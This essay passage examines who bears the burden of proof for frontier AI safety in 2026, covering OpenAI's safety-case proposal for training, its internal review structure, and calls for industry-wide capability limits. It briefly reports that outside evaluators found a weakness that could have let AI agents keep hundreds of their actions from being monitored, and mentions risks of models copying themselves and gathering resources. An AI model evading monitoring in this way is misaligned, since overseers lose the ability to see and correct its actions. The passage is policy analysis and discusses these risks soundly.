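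### Who has to show what in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed to understand such risks. As Häggström points out, the company released the model anyway. By 2026, OpenAI was publicly accepting more of the burden. In September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

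On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before they train a frontier model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the training. The managers responsible for the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

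This requires the people who want to train a model to make their case first, but they make it to their own colleagues. A safety case also mainly meets the burden of proof. A could prove that its system has a 10% risk and still owe the woman a reason for exposing her to it. The word "acceptably" covers whether the exposure is justified, and the people exposed might judge that differently from the managers.

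OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's guidelines did not cover the use of finished models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought fully carrying them out would be a great improvement.

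OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, and a company's burden of proof is much lighter when it can decide for itself that it has met it.

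In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company's safety advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

By 1 December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that every company should have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They also said that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities. They thought common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. If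 every company obeyed the same standards, a company could no longer defend a dangerous launch by saying that a competitor would have built something worse.

The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published. Unless regulators can tell when a model has reached the limit, they won't know when its developer has to start justifying itself.

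Opponents of a slowdown put the burden of justification on its supporters. The Cato Institute, which objected that a pause would delay medical breakthroughs, treated continued development as the default and asked those who would interrupt it to justify the delay. The September accord between six companies and President Trump has a similar default, since the companies may keep building while the outside auditors work.
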